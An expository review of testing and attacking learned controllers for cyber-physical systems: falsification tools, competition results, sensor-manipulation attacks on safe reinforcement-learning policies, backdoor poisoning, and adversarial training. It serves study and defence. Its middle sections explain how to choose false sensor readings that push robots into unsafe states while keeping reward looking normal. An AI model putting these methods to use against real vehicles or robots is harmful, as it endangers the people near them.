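Castiglioni and colleagues' Robustness Temporal Logic (RobTL) needs only simulations. An STL score compares one run with a requirement, whereas a RobTL formula compares all of a system's likely behaviour with its behaviour under a given attack. For example, it can require that if an attack has only a small effect at first, the system returns to nearly normal within a set time. The result can be "unknown" if the estimated difference is close to the permitted limit and there are too few simulated runs to tell which is larger. RobTL also tests only the attacks that someone has described, while Xiang and colleagues' ratio covers every error within the permitted range.

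That ratio is defined only for systems that have a positive margin without an attack. The first cart scored 1 only because of where it started, and it fails this condition once its starting position can vary. If it starts at 8.1 metres with a perfect sensor, its distances are 8.1, 6.1, 4.1, 2.1 and 1.1, which breaks the rule without an attack.

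## Can search find violations before deployment?

The first cart broke its rule without an attack when it started at 8.1 metres instead of 8. An engineer with a simulator could have found this by trying a few starting positions. Falsification automates this search. A program looks for a run with a negative robustness score, which is a counterexample to the claim that the system always satisfies its formula.

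The search varies whatever the engineers can't fix in advance: the starting state $x_0$, disturbances $w$ such as wind or a driver's use of the pedals, and, if the simulator models them, sensor errors $e$. If $\xi(x_0,w,e)$ is the resulting run, the problem is

$$\min_{x_0,\,w,\,e}\ \rho\big(\varphi,\ \xi(x_0,w,e),\ 0\big).$$

A falsifier repeats three steps:

1. Simulate the system with one choice of $x_0$, $w$ and $e$.
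2. Score the run, and stop if the score is negative.
3. Otherwise, use the scores so far to propose the next choice.

Suppose the search first starts the cart 9.5 metres from the wall. The cart stops 2.5 metres from the wall and scores 0.5. From 9.2 metres it scores 0.2, which suggests that starting closer is worse, and from 8.9 metres it scores −0.1. A yes/no verdict would have labelled the first two runs "safe" without indicating where to search next.

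*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives a larger example, in which a simulated car must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. To make the search finite, the paper describes the throttle by seven settings spread over 50 seconds and the brake by three, and interpolates between them. Full throttle for the first three settings and none afterwards gives a score of 0.42, while full throttle throughout gives −0.21.

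Reducing the inputs to ten numbers also limits what the search can find. Three brake settings over 50 seconds can't represent a one-second tap on the pedal, so no search method would test one.

### Where the score gives no direction

If the cart starts at 8 metres and the search varies only a constant error in its distance sensor, the score jumps from 1 to −1 as soon as the error is positive. The search therefore has no gradient to follow towards the failure, although half of random guesses between −0.1 and 0.1 metres would find it.

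Formulas about gears have the same problem, because a gear is a whole number. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues found that the score stays at fixed levels such as 0.5 while the throttle changes. In their main comparison, their search found no violation of two of the four gear formulas in any of its ten runs.

When a formula combines quantities in different units, the one with larger numbers can mask the others in the score. One formula for the same car requires that if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the speed stays below 35 for the first 4 seconds. A violation needs a slow engine and a fast car. If the engine peaks at 3,500, the score is 500 whether the car reaches a speed of 20 or 30, so the score doesn't help the search find higher speeds. The tool ForeSee avoids this by scoring one part of the formula numerically at a time and treating the rest as true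 or false.

### How methods choose the next input

Simulated annealing, unlike random search, uses earlier scores to guide the search. It makes a small random change to the current input and keeps the change if the score falls. If the score rises by $\Delta$, it keeps the change with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where the "temperature" $T$ shrinks over time. A rise of 0.3 has a 74 per cent chance of acceptance at $T=1$ but only 5 per cent at $T=0.1$. The search can therefore escape a local minimum, where every small change raises the score, more easily early on.

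Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores so far. The model predicts a score and an uncertainty for each untried input, and the search picks inputs where the prediction is low or very uncertain. This takes more computation per step, which is worthwhile when each simulation is slow.

A reinforcement-learning falsifier trains a policy to cause violations. The policy chooses the input piece by piece during the run, so it can react to what the system is doing. One such tool, CRLFal, rewards each step according to how much the latest behaviour contributed to a violation.

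Several toolboxes supply the simulation loop and the scoring. In *Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Yusuf and Gaaloul (2025) describe S-TaLiRo, a widely used MATLAB toolbox, which they ran with simulated annealing. Breach is a similar toolbox, and ForeSee builds on it. Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry note in *RampoNN* (2025) that VerifAI samples structured scenarios and extends falsification to systems with machine-learned components.

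### The 2026 competition

ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition, compares falsifiers on shared simulations. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) gives the rules and results. Each tool gets ten runs per formula, with up to 1,500 simulations in each run.

One system uses a neural network to hold a levitating magnet at a target position $r$, and the search chooses how the target changes. If $p$ is the magnet's actual position, the formula is

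$$\Box_{[1,37]}\big(|p-r|>0.005+0.03|r|\ \Rightarrow\ \Diamond_{[0,2]}\Box_{[0,1]}\,|p-r|<0.005+0.03|r|\big).$$

Whenever the magnet is off target by more than roughly 3 per cent, it must return to that tolerance within 2 seconds and stay there for 1 second. The table compares this requirement with the car's speed limit, which involves no neural network. Both columns use the competition's fixed input format, and the averages include only successful runs.

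| Search method (tool) | Car exceeds 120 | Magnet breaks its formula |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 of 10 runs | 10 of 10, after 277 simulations |
| Simulated annealing (ATheNA) | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10, after 53 |
| Bayesian optimisation (Ψ-TaLiRo) | 5 of 10, after 1,132 | 10 of 10, after 76 |
| Reinforcement learning (CRLFal) | 10 of 10, after 31 | no result |
| Language model (GLLMPro) | 10 of 10, after 1 | 10 of 10, after 158 |

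Every tool tested on the magnet model, including random search, found an input that violated the model's formula. Guided search needed fewer simulations, but ATheNA's figure doesn't isolate the effect of annealing, because its team studied each model and wrote hints for the search. The magnet hint, which was to make the target low at second 20, had four times the weight of the STL score. The competition's checking software also did not confirm ATheNA's magnet results.

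The ranking of the tools depends heavily on the formula, and the organisers declined to name a winner. When the magnet's tolerance goes from 3 to 4 per cent, Bayesian optimisation drops from ten successes to none, while the language model still succeeds in all ten runs, after 170 simulations on average. The Bayesian tool shares one budget of 1,500 simulations among all of a system's formulas, which puts it at a disadvantage here.

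The language model succeeded immediately with the car because it could use prior information about what a throttle does. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested this with their own tool. Given only numbered inputs and scores, a small model needed an average of 25.2 simulations to make the car break the speed limit, and it failed in one run of ten. When it was also given the formula and the signal names, it needed an average of 1.4 simulations and succeeded in every run.

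With a stronger model, their tool ranked first or tied for first on 14 of 21 formulas against the 2025 tools, but it found a violation of the magnet's formula in only one of ten runs. This is partly because each run was limited to 100 simulations. General knowledge of the world is probably also less useful for finding the quirks of a particular neural network.

The search cannot alter sensor readings in any of the competition's systems. The results therefore show how well these methods find violations, but they are little evidence of any controller's resistance to manipulation.

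### RampoNN: discarding safe behaviour first

RampoNN, from November 2025, searches only the parts of the search space that it cannot first prove safe. The controllers in its tests are ordinary programs, and the neural networks model the physical system and the formula. A program with $k$ branches can take $k^H$ paths through $H$ control steps. Tsujio and colleagues' engine controller has four branches, so ten steps allow more than a million paths.

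The method first computes the range of commands that each branch can produce. For a given sequence of branches, it then bounds the reachable set, meaning all the states the system could enter, and passes those bounds through the network that encodes the formula. This yields a lowest and a highest possible score:

- If the lowest score is positive, every run with that sequence is safe, and the method discards all its continuations.
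- If the highest score is negative, every such run violates the formula.
- If the range includes zero, the method extends the sequence by another branch and tries again.

RampoNN uses S-TaLiRo to search the sequences that remain uncertain at the end. The search varies the starting state and a signal $s_t$ added to the sensor output, so the program computes its command from $h(x_t)+s_t$ instead of the true measurement $h(x_t)$. RampoNN is therefore one of the few falsifiers covered here that search over false readings. The only stated limit on these readings is that they must make the program take the chosen branch.

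Discarding works only if the bounds are tight. Tsujio and colleagues use networks built from Bernstein polynomials, which are easier to bound than ordinary ReLU networks, whose output consists of many flat pieces. For two large engine models of similar size, the computed region was about 20 times as large as the one they found by sampling with the polynomial network, and about 18,700 times as large with the ReLU network. (Their text says that the polynomial region was only 19 per cent too large, but the volumes in their table give 1,900 per cent.)

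The comparison used a water tank and a car engine, with 2 to 10 control steps and a three-hour limit. S-TaLiRo alone ran out of time before finding the violations that need long sequences. RampoNN found the most violations and was the only tool to find the deepest ones in the engine at ten steps. The largest reduction in search time was 98.27 per cent.

In a second test, a developer used RampoNN to repair an engine controller. The formula required the speed to stay below 100 or the engine to stay below 4,300 revolutions per minute. RampoNN found a violation in the first version in 40 seconds. The developer added a branch for speeds above 80, and in just over a minute RampoNN found a new violation in the switch to that branch. It ran for 17 minutes on the third version and found no violations.

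That result is weaker than a proof. The discarded sequences are safe if the network's modelling error stays within an assumed limit, but S-TaLiRo can miss a violation in the remaining sequences. Tsujio and colleagues therefore call the method sound but not complete, meaning that the violations it reports are real but it may not report all of them.

### ROVER: a regulator's view from outside

RampoNN needs the control program and a model of the physics, and a regulator may have neither. *ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025), also from November, proposes a test for a regulator who can only watch a robot policy run. The regulator writes STL rules, scores recorded runs against them and tells the designers which rules the policy needs to follow better. The designers then change the reward and retrain the policy.

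They tried this on a driving policy for the video game *Mario Kart* and a navigation policy for a small wheeled robot, scoring 100 runs of each policy before and after retraining.

| Rule | Runs that satisfy it, before → after (%) | Worst score, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Stay below 90 km/h | 30 → 83 | −12 → −10 |
| Return to the track within 60 steps | 8 → 99 | −19 → −19 |
| Don't accelerate until a sharp turn ends | 87 → 95 | −2.14 → −2.14 |
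| End sharp turns within 50 steps | 9 → 36 | −0.03 → −0.03 |
| Reach the goal within 800 steps | 18 → 54 | −1.66 → −0.88 |
| Leave an obstacle's surroundings within 50 steps | 45 → 67 | −0.23 → −0.22 |

The average gain is 39.5 percentage points. Sakano and colleagues report 43.8, apparently because they used the 53-point gain for sharp turns from one caption instead of the 27-point gain in the table beneath it.

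Retraining made violations rarer but not always milder, which a regulator who looked only at the pass rate would miss. The retrained driver failed to return to the track in only one run of 100, but that run scored as badly as the worst run before retraining. The average violation of the rule about accelerating became more severe, going from −1.56 to −2.13.

ROVER samples ordinary runs rather than searching for failures, and Sakano and colleagues say that it does not address rare events. If one of 100 independent runs fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as 4.7 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

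### When the search finds nothing

A search that finds no violation may have used the wrong method. The competition includes a steam condenser whose recurrent neural network controller must keep the pressure between 87 and 87.5 from second 30 to second 35. In 2026, no tool that reported results for it found a violation. But in 2025, FReaK found one in all ten of its runs, after 45 simulations on average (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report*). FReaK learns a simplified model of the system, computes the model's reachable sets and solves for the worst run. It did not enter in 2026, so someone who read only that year's report could think the controller met the requirement.

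Random testing supports a more definite conclusion. Suppose a fraction $p$ of runs fails. The chance that $n$ independent runs contain no failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the largest failure rate still compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

Bounding the violation rate at one in a million therefore takes about 3 million runs without a violation. The test runs must come from the same conditions as deployment, and the controller must stay the same throughout. The formula doesn't apply to 1,500 runs of simulated annealing, because each input depends on earlier scores.

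Some tools use a guided search to estimate the share of inputs that fail. Part-X, a tool in the Ψ-TaLiRo toolbox, fits a statistical model of the score and reports 95 per cent bounds on that share. These bounds can be wrong. For a formula that requires the car to stay in second gear for 2.5 seconds after entering it, Part-X gave an upper bound of zero, even though it found violations in all ten runs. Random search finds a violation of the same formula after 74 simulations on average, so more than one input in a hundred fails. Part-X assumes that the score varies continuously within small regions, which is doubtful for gears.

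The $3/n$ bound is better justified, but it covers only inputs that arise by chance. Random search never got the car above 120 in ten runs of 1,500 simulations each. With 15,000 clean tests, the bound puts the failing share of random pedal inputs below 0.02 per cent, but it gives no assurance about a driver who holds the throttle down.

An attacker chooses inputs deliberately and can exploit failures that random tests miss. If one pattern of sensor errors in 10,000 makes a controller crash, 10,000 random tests have a 37 per cent chance of missing every such pattern. An attacker who finds one can use it whenever the same situation arises. Attackers can also run falsifiers, and one who controls only the sensors has fewer variables to search than an engineer who must also consider wind and starting positions. To rule out such an attack, the engineer needs a proof that covers every permitted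 error.

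## How much sensor manipulation makes a trained controller violate its constraint?

Very small changes to sensor readings can make a trained controller violate its constraint. When Jiang and colleagues altered the readings of a simulated motor controller by at most 0.01, its violation rate rose from under 1 per cent to 18.8 per cent. A navigation controller violated its constraint in 5.6 per cent of runs at that budget and in 74.6 per cent at 0.15. The aim of the attack also matters, since false readings that worsen a controller's performance often leave it safe, but ones that improve its performance can make it dangerous.

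### Aiming at the safety requirement

Jiang and colleagues trained controllers for four simulated systems, using the STL score as the reward. In PointGoal, a small robot must reach a goal and stay out of three hazard zones. In CarCircle, a car must reach a set speed as it circles and avoid hitting the walls. In the other two, a motor must turn to a target angle, and a bicycle model must reach a target speed and steering angle. Each of these two must also avoid two unsafe regions. All four formulas have the form "eventually reach the goal, and always stay safe". Without an attack, the controllers reached their goals in more than 95 per cent of runs and broke the safety rule in fewer than 2 per cent.

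At each time step, the attack looks for readings within the budget that lower the next step's safety score as much as possible. A white-box attacker can compute these readings directly, while grey-box and black-box attackers train substitutes for whatever they do not know. The table shows what percentage of 500 runs broke the safety rule, with each run starting from a random point.

| Budget | PointGoal, white-box / black-box | CarCircle | Motor | Bicycle |
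|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.6 / 5.2 | 23.2 / 12.8 | 18.8 / 13.2 | 18.4 / 13.0 |
| 0.05 | 14.0 / 9.8 | 48.8 / 15.6 | 19.4 / 14.8 | 32.2 / 20.0 |
| 0.10 | 45.0 / 20.8 | 84.2 / 16.8 | 33.6 / 19.0 | 44.8 / 25.8 |
| 0.15 | 74.6 / 38.6 | 90.4 / 19.2 | 46.0 / 22.4 | 46.2 / 28.8 |

The threshold varies. PointGoal is fairly safe up to a manipulation of 0.05 and then deteriorates quickly, while the motor is already unsafe at 0.01 and hardly any worse at 0.05.

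Keeping the controller secret reduces violations but does not prevent them. On CarCircle at 0.15, an attacker who knows both the policy and the dynamics causes violations in 90.4 per cent of runs, compared with 32.6 per cent for one who knows only the policy and 26.8 per cent for one who knows only the dynamics. Jiang and colleagues suggest that manipulated readings that work against a substitute policy do not always work against the real one. Even so, the black-box attacker raised every system's violation rate from under 2 per cent to at least 19 per cent.

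The paper's formal definition of a successful attack uses the altered readings, so it would count a run as a violation even if only the false distance were too short. But the experiments end a run when the system itself breaks the rule, so the percentages presumably measure violations in the true state.

### Why a lower reward can leave the controller safe

Earlier attacks on reinforcement learning were mostly designed to reduce the reward. Jiang and colleagues tested three of them. One uses the victim's critic to find readings with a low predicted reward, and another trains an attacker on the negative of the victim's reward. The third, the action-difference attack, makes the policy's action as different as possible from its normal one. At a budget of 0.15, these attacks caused violations in 7 to 11 per cent of PointGoal runs and 10 to 17 per cent of CarCircle runs.

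The arithmetic of the STL score explains part of this. Take again the cart that must come within 3.5 metres of a wall and stay below 3 metres per second. Normally it comes as close as 3 metres and never exceeds 2.5 metres per second, so both parts score 0.5 and the whole formula scores 0.5. An attacker has two options:

- False readings make the cart stop 6 metres away. The goal part scores −2.5, the safety part still scores at least 0.5, and the whole formula scores −2.5.
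- False readings make the cart reach the goal at 3.4 metres per second. The goal part scores 0.5, the safety part scores −0.4, and the whole formula scores −0.4.

An attacker who wants the lowest reward chooses the first option, which leaves the cart safe but useless. Jiang and colleagues make the same argument for any moment when the system is safe but has not yet reached its goal. The score then consists only of the goal part, so an attack that lowers the score works against the goal.

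The paper's results support its argument less well than it suggests. At the largest budget, 84 to 88 per cent of PointGoal runs still reached the goal under the three attacks, whereas few would have if the attacks had worked as the argument describes. The attacks therefore did little harm of any kind. They were also at a disadvantage because they had to work through a substitute policy and obey a stealth rule that forbids readings in which the goal looks further away than it is. The substitute policy makes the black-box results the fair comparison. On the motor, the black-box safety attack was barely ahead of the best of the three, at 22.4 per cent against 21.2, a gap that chance could easily produce in 500 runs.

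Better evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who attacked policies trained to keep their average cost per episode below 5. They chose the false readings that would reduce the reward most. For a four-legged "ant" robot rewarded for running fast, the reward fell from about 700 to 498, while the average cost was 0.03. The average cost stayed below 1.2 in all four tasks tested this way. A robot that runs more slowly is less likely to break a speed limit or leave its corridor.

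Cart-Pole reverses the pattern because doing the task and staying safe are nearly the same thing there. In Jiang and colleagues' version, the formula is

$$\Box_{[0,5]}\big(|x|<0.4\,\wedge\,|\theta|<0.2\big)\ \wedge\ \Diamond_{[0,2]}\Box_{[0,1]}\,|\theta|<0.05,$$

where $x$ is the cart's position in metres and $\theta$ the pole's tilt in radians. The cart must stay near the centre with the pole up, and early on it must hold the pole almost vertical for a second. The easiest way to lower that score is to let the pole fall. At a budget of 0.02, every controller run satisfied the formula under every attack. At 0.03, the attacker trained to minimise reward made every run fail, while the black-box safety attack left 54 per cent of runs satisfying it.

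### Raising the reward

Liu and colleagues' maximum-reward attack tries to raise the victim's reward, whereas attacks usually try to lower it. It applies their theorem about tempting policies by picking the sensor readings for which the victim's critic predicts the highest future reward. Their maximum-cost attack does the same with a critic for future cost. Both attacks need access to the victim's networks.

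The attack experiments used a car, a drone and the ant, with two tasks each. In Run, the robot earns reward for moving fast and incurs cost for breaking a speed limit or leaving a corridor. In Circle, it earns reward for following a circle that is wider than the region where it may go. The budget was 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the others. The values are averages over five trained policies with 50 episodes each.

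| Task | Cost, no attack | Random noise | Maximum-cost | Maximum-reward | Reward, no attack → maximum-reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 0.2 | 16.7 | 184.0 | 184.1 | 561 → 625 |
| Drone-Run | 0.0 | 20.5 | 79.0 | 78.8 | 346 → 359 |
| Ant-Run | 1.3 | 2.2 | 65.6 | 120.7 | 703 → 714 |
| Car-Circle | 1.3 | 29.6 | 38.6 | 89.2 | 447 → 296 |
| Drone-Circle | 4.6 | 14.3 | 24.1 | 20.0 | 707 → 122 |
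| Ant-Circle | 4.5 | 4.9 | 67.4 | 80.6 | 187 → 232 |

A Car-Run episode lasts 200 steps, so a cost of 184 means the car violated its constraint for most of the run. Its reward also rose by 11 per cent.

The theory explains only some of the results in the table. In Car-Circle and Drone-Circle, the maximum-reward attack sharply lowered the reward instead of raising it, yet the cost still rose. The critic's predictions are only estimates and may be poor in situations that did not occur in the policy's training.

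In the random-noise column, the average cost went over the limit of 5 in four of the six tasks, even though no attacker chose the false readings. These policies had trained on perfect readings, and for several of them ordinary sensor noise of the same size would have been a serious problem.

The action-difference attack caused far more constraint violation on the drones than on Car-Run. On Car-Run its average cost was only 0.04, less than that of random noise. On the drones its average costs were 48.3 and 42.0, and on Drone-Circle its cost was higher than that of either new attack. A car that steers or accelerates wrongly may just slow down, but a drone has to keep correcting itself to stay in the air, so almost any large change to its actions is probably dangerous.

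### Does the training method matter?

Liu and colleagues trained their policies with a Lagrangian method. Jiang and colleagues used STL scores in their main experiment and also attacked policies from four algorithms that keep reward and cost separate: PPO-Lagrangian, CPO, CVPO and FOCOPS. The table compares violation rates at a budget of 0.15. Where several policies or attacks share a cell, the cell gives the lowest and highest rates.

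| Attack | PointGoal, STL | PointGoal, separate cost | CarCircle, STL | CarCircle, separate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box safety attack | 74.6 | 67.4–80.4 | 90.4 | 55.2–65.8 |
| Black-box safety attack | 38.6 | 19.2–27.4 | 19.2 | 17.6–22.0 |
| Three reward-lowering attacks | 6.8–11.4 | 12.4–19.0 | 10.4–16.8 | 8.6–13.6 |
| Maximum-cost | not tested | 23.6–41.6 | not tested | 47.0–54.3 |
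| Maximum-reward | not tested | 20.9–32.0 | not tested | 22.2–28.1 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that training on an STL score makes a policy more resistant to reward-lowering attacks. This held on PointGoal but not on CarCircle, where the STL policy did no better than the others and the highest rate for any reward-lowering attack was against it. It was also clearly the worst under the white-box attack. Neither training method produced a policy that was hard to attack, and the task affected the results as much as the method did.

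The lower rows matter to anyone testing a controller, because both of the older attacks from 2022 caused violations more often than the new black-box attack for all four algorithms on both tasks. Against PPO-Lagrangian on CarCircle, the maximum-cost attack caused violations in 54.3 per cent of runs and the new one in 22.0 per cent. The maximum-reward attack was ahead by only 0.2 percentage points there, but by more in every other case. The comparison was fair, because the older attacks also used a critic that the attacker had trained. Jiang and colleagues discuss only the three reward-lowering attacks when they say that their black-box method outperforms the baselines.

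A plausible reason is that the two methods search differently. The black-box safety attack first picks one harmful action and then looks for readings that bring the controller close to it. If the budget is too small to reach that action, the nearest one available may be harmless. The maximum-cost attack instead compares the actions it can cause and takes the one with the highest predicted cost.

Results also vary widely between algorithms. In Liu and colleagues' Car-Run task, the maximum-cost attack produced a cost of 184 against PPO-Lagrangian but only 27 against FOCOPS and 23 against CVPO. All three were almost perfectly safe without an attack, so testing them only under those conditions would not have revealed the difference.

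### Attackers who do not know the constraint

The black-box attacker in Jiang and colleagues' experiment still knows the safety formula. Fan and colleagues (May 2026) removed that requirement with an attacker that mines the formula's numbers from recorded runs. In PointCircle, where a robot circles between two walls, mining 100 episodes gave limits of ±1.0086 metres, while the true limits were ±1 metre. This error hardly hurts the attacker, because the mined limits are slightly wider and any run that breaks them also breaks the true ones.

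For the attack to work, someone has to guess the form of the rule, and the recordings have to include the cost at each step, which the attacker uses to discard unsafe runs. Someone who only films the robot from a distance doesn't have these costs.

Unlike the earlier attacks, this one alters readings only when the mined safety score is low compared with the last few steps. With white-box access and a budget of 0.20, it caused violations in more than 90 per cent of PointCircle runs. The same was true at a budget of 0.15 for a simulated swimmer with limits on its speed and sideways position.

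The results on the third system, a version of PointGoal with eight obstacles, are harder to interpret because the trained controller violated its constraint in most runs even without an attack. Fan and colleagues had set the cost limit to zero and counted any approach within 5 centimetres of an obstacle as a violation. The attack reduced the share of safe runs from 41 per cent to 10 per cent, whereas the swimmer was safe in 72 per cent of runs before it was attacked. Attacking a controller that already fails in most runs is weak evidence about whether false readings can make a good one fail. The average cost is more informative here, since it rose from 9 to more than 60.

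Fan and colleagues state that their black-box attack significantly outperforms random noise, a gradient-based attack and the maximum-cost attack, but their efficiency figures do not clearly support this. They define efficiency as the average cost of an episode divided by the budget. The black-box attack's efficiency ranges from 0.00 to 0.02. Across eleven combinations of system and budget, it is higher than that of all three alternatives in three, equal to that of the best alternative in two and lower than it in six. The gradient-based attack reaches 0.08 in one of those six.

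The figures do not fit the definition either. A cost above 400 at a budget of 0.20 should give an efficiency above 2,000, but the table lists 0.57. The definition is also odd because it does not subtract the cost that occurs without an attack, so doing nothing to the PointGoal robot would score 919 at a nominal budget of 0.01.

The black-box results may be weak because the substitute policies were poor. The substitute swimmer policy had an average cost of 162, compared with 3.7 for the victim, so readings that mislead the substitute would not necessarily mislead the victim.

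### Learning from recordings of safe behaviour

*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, February 2026) describes an attack whose only information about the victim is 20 recorded episodes of safe driving or flying. The attacker doesn't need the formula or any record of cost, but does need a simulator or other environment that matches the task. It trains its own policy there and learns what distinguishes the situations that policy visits from those in the recordings. It then guesses that the situations the safe controller avoids are dangerous.

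The attack based on this guess raised the average cost from 0.1 to 257 in 300-step episodes of a car task with a speed limit and a corridor, and from 0 to 256 on the matching drone task, both at a budget of 0.20. It did more damage than random noise in 12 of 15 combinations of task and budget. In 7 of these, it also beat the maximum-cost and maximum-reward attacks, even though those had access to the victim's own critics.

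The attack also works with recordings of a different safe policy for the same task. The median damage was then 1.03 times what it was with recordings of the attacked controller itself. A company that publishes example runs to help others train safe robots may therefore also help someone attack a competitor's robot.

Policies trained with FOCOPS withstood much more manipulation on the car task. They drove more slowly, with a return of 721 to 794 instead of 853, and the larger margin below the speed limit protected them. They had no violations at budgets up to 0.10, and at 0.20 their cost was between 29 and 68.

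The drone that flies in circles shows why total cost can mislead. As the budget grew from 0.01 to 0.20, the share of unsafe steps rose from 9 to 26 per cent, but total cost eventually fell because 94 per cent of episodes ended early. A drone that crashes at once accumulates very little cost. This may also explain why Liu and colleagues found a modest cost but a collapse in reward on Drone-Circle.

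Attackers can also interfere before deployment. In *Backdoor Attacks on Safe Reinforcement Learning-Enabled Cyber–Physical Systems*, Jiang, Liu and Kong tampered with at most 2 per cent of the training steps of STL-trained policies. This planted unsafe behaviour that mostly stayed hidden until a particular reading or situation triggered it.

### A robot on a real track

The demonstration study also includes a physical test, for which Fan and colleagues trained a small wheeled robot to drive round an indoor track. Its policy receives 130 numbers, of which 128 are a compressed description of the camera image and the other two are forward speed and turning rate. The attack could change each number by up to 0.1.

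The robot left the track in 17 of 19 attacked drives, typically about 93 steps into a 300-step drive. It stayed on the track in all 20 drives without an attack and all 5 with random noise of the same size. Two action-difference attacks that used the same substitute policy forced it off in 10 of 25 drives.

This experiment is more convincing than most of the simulations in one respect. The policy had trained on the real robot, with its sensor noise, and random changes to the readings did not disrupt it, so the damage came from the specific readings chosen and not just from the size of the changes. But there were few drives, and the researchers did not randomize the order of attacked and unattacked ones, though each session ended with an unattacked drive.

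The attack changed the 128 numbers after the robot's software had computed them, which requires access to the inside of that software. The test did not include physical attempts to fool the camera, such as shining a light at the robot or putting a sticker on the track, and it is unclear whether these could produce the particular numbers the attack needs.

### What counts as hidden

All of these researchers call their attacks stealthy, but they define the word differently. At minimum, it means that no reading changes by more than the budget. Liu and colleagues also require that the reward not fall, arguing that task performance is easy to monitor, whereas a safety violation may produce no signal until the collision. They ignore suspiciously high rewards because, they argue, an operator is likely to set an alarm for a car that arrives late but not for one that arrives early.

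Jiang and colleagues use a weaker condition, which requires the goal score calculated from the altered readings to be higher than the score from the true readings at the same moment. A vehicle can therefore appear to be progressing well while it drives into a hazard. The white-box attack at 0.15 counts as stealthy even though only 19.6 per cent of PointGoal runs reached the goal under it. The attack would deceive a program that tracks progress from the sensor data, but a person at the destination would notice that the vehicle had not arrived.

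Reward can also stay high while an attack makes a controller unsafe. In the driving simulator MetaDrive, the return was 247 to 256 under attack, against 257 without, while the cost rose from 0.01 to as much as 11.9. The drone's corridor task in the demonstration study is a weaker example. Its return rose from 829 to 964 as the budget and the cost grew, which the researchers cite as a sign that reward can mask danger. But the drone earned 1,137 without an attack, so an operator who knew its usual performance would have seen a clear drop at every budget.

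Jiang and colleagues mention that other research on sensor attacks measures stealth against an actual detector. None of the attacks tested here had to evade one. A simple detector could compare each reading with the previous one and with the last action. Distance errors that switch direction between readings should be easy to detect, because they imply a sudden jump in speed. An attacker who had to keep consecutive readings consistent would have fewer false readings to choose from, so the violation rates would probably be lower.

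### What a budget means in practice

A budget of 0.15 has no physical meaning without units, and the experiments apply the same number to every reading, whatever it measures. In PointCircle, if the position reading is in metres, 0.15 is 15 per cent of the distance from the centre to a wall. The swimmer's speed limit is 0.2282 metres per second, so if its speed reading uses those units, 0.15 is about two thirds of the limit. Lowering the reading by that much would make a swimmer at the limit appear to be moving at about a third of its true speed.

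For Cart-Pole, a budget of 0.03 would permit errors of 3 centimetres in position and 1.7 degrees in tilt. The formula requires the pole to stay within 2.9 degrees of vertical, so the permitted tilt error is more than half the tolerance. Other readings have no obvious physical size. For example, the PointGoal robot in the mining study receives obstacle readings that grow as an obstacle gets closer, and converting a change of 0.20 into centimetres requires the sensor's scale.

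The demonstration study states that its budgets are specific to each environment. They go up to 0.20 for the cars and one of the drones but only to 0.007 in MetaDrive. A claim that a controller "withstands 0.05" therefore does not transfer between systems. An engineer would do better to give each sensor its own budget, based on what an attacker or a fault could do to it.

In MetaDrive, the cost is the number of steps at more than 10 kilometres per hour, in episodes of up to 1,001 steps. The researchers record collisions separately. An average cost of 11.9 violates "always stay below the limit", but the car exceeds this low limit only briefly. On the drone task, a much larger share of steps was unsafe, at 256 out of 300.

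The main difficulty in carrying out such an attack is access, because the attacker has to sit between the sensors and the controller, inside the vehicle's network or its software. In every experiment, the attacker can alter all the readings, and in most it does so at every step. It must also know the true readings first, since it calculates the false ones from them. Liu and colleagues report that their search takes less than 10 milliseconds, which is fast enough for a robot that acts 50 times a second, or once every 20 milliseconds.

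An attacker with that much access might not bother with small changes, since they could replace the readings altogether or send their own commands to the motors. Small changes make sense mainly for an attacker who wants the failure to look like an accident. None of these experiments tested a trained controller against lidar spoofing, which requires no access to the vehicle's software.

All of these attack papers except Liu and colleagues' come from one group at the University of Notre Dame, and most of the controllers attacked were simple simulated ones trained without noise. The exact percentages will not transfer to a commercial vehicle. There is better evidence that carefully chosen readings do far more harm than random ones, since two separate groups found this in simulation and it held on the one real robot.

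In one respect, though, the figures probably understate the danger, because an attack experiment finds some harmful readings but not necessarily the worst ones. Jiang and colleagues point out that even their white-box attack looks only one step ahead and that a planned sequence of false readings could do more damage. The maximum-cost attack, which used the robot's own cost critic, forced the robot off the track in only 3 of 10 drives, mainly because the attack made it slow down. A tester who tried only that attack would have thought the robot fairly resistant, but an attack with less access forced it off in 17 of 19 drives.

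## Can training against manipulated inputs keep the controller safe?

A controller trained on manipulated readings is usually much harder to attack. Liu and colleagues used such training to cut the safety penalty caused by their strongest attack on a simulated car from 184 per episode to almost zero. However, the training usually reduces reward somewhat, and the protection can fail against attacks absent from the training.

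### Training as a contest

Ordinary training looks for the policy that does best on accurate readings. Robust training looks for the policy whose worst result is best:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu}\ J_r(\pi\circ\nu).$$

Here $J_r(\pi\circ\nu)$ is the expected total reward when an attacker $\nu$ changes the policy's readings within the budget. To protect an STL formula, one can replace the reward with the robustness score. Both carts from earlier score about 1 with accurate sensors. If readings can be off by 0.1 metres, the worst score is −1 for the cart that stops abruptly and 0.9 for the smooth one, so the max-min rule selects the smooth cart.

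Liu and colleagues keep reward and safety cost separate. They look for the policy with the highest reward under attack among those that satisfy

$$J_c(\pi\circ\nu)\le d\quad\text{for every permitted }\nu.$$

No training run can try every attacker, so they use one at a time, in a loop:

1. Run the current policy in the simulator while the attacker alters its readings.
2. Update the policy and the Lagrange multiplier, using the reward and cost from the true states.
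3. Update the reward and cost critics, which the attacker uses to choose its next false readings.
4. Raise the perturbation budget slightly, until it reaches its final value.

The budget starts small because a strong attacker at the outset can stop the policy from exploring enough to learn anything.

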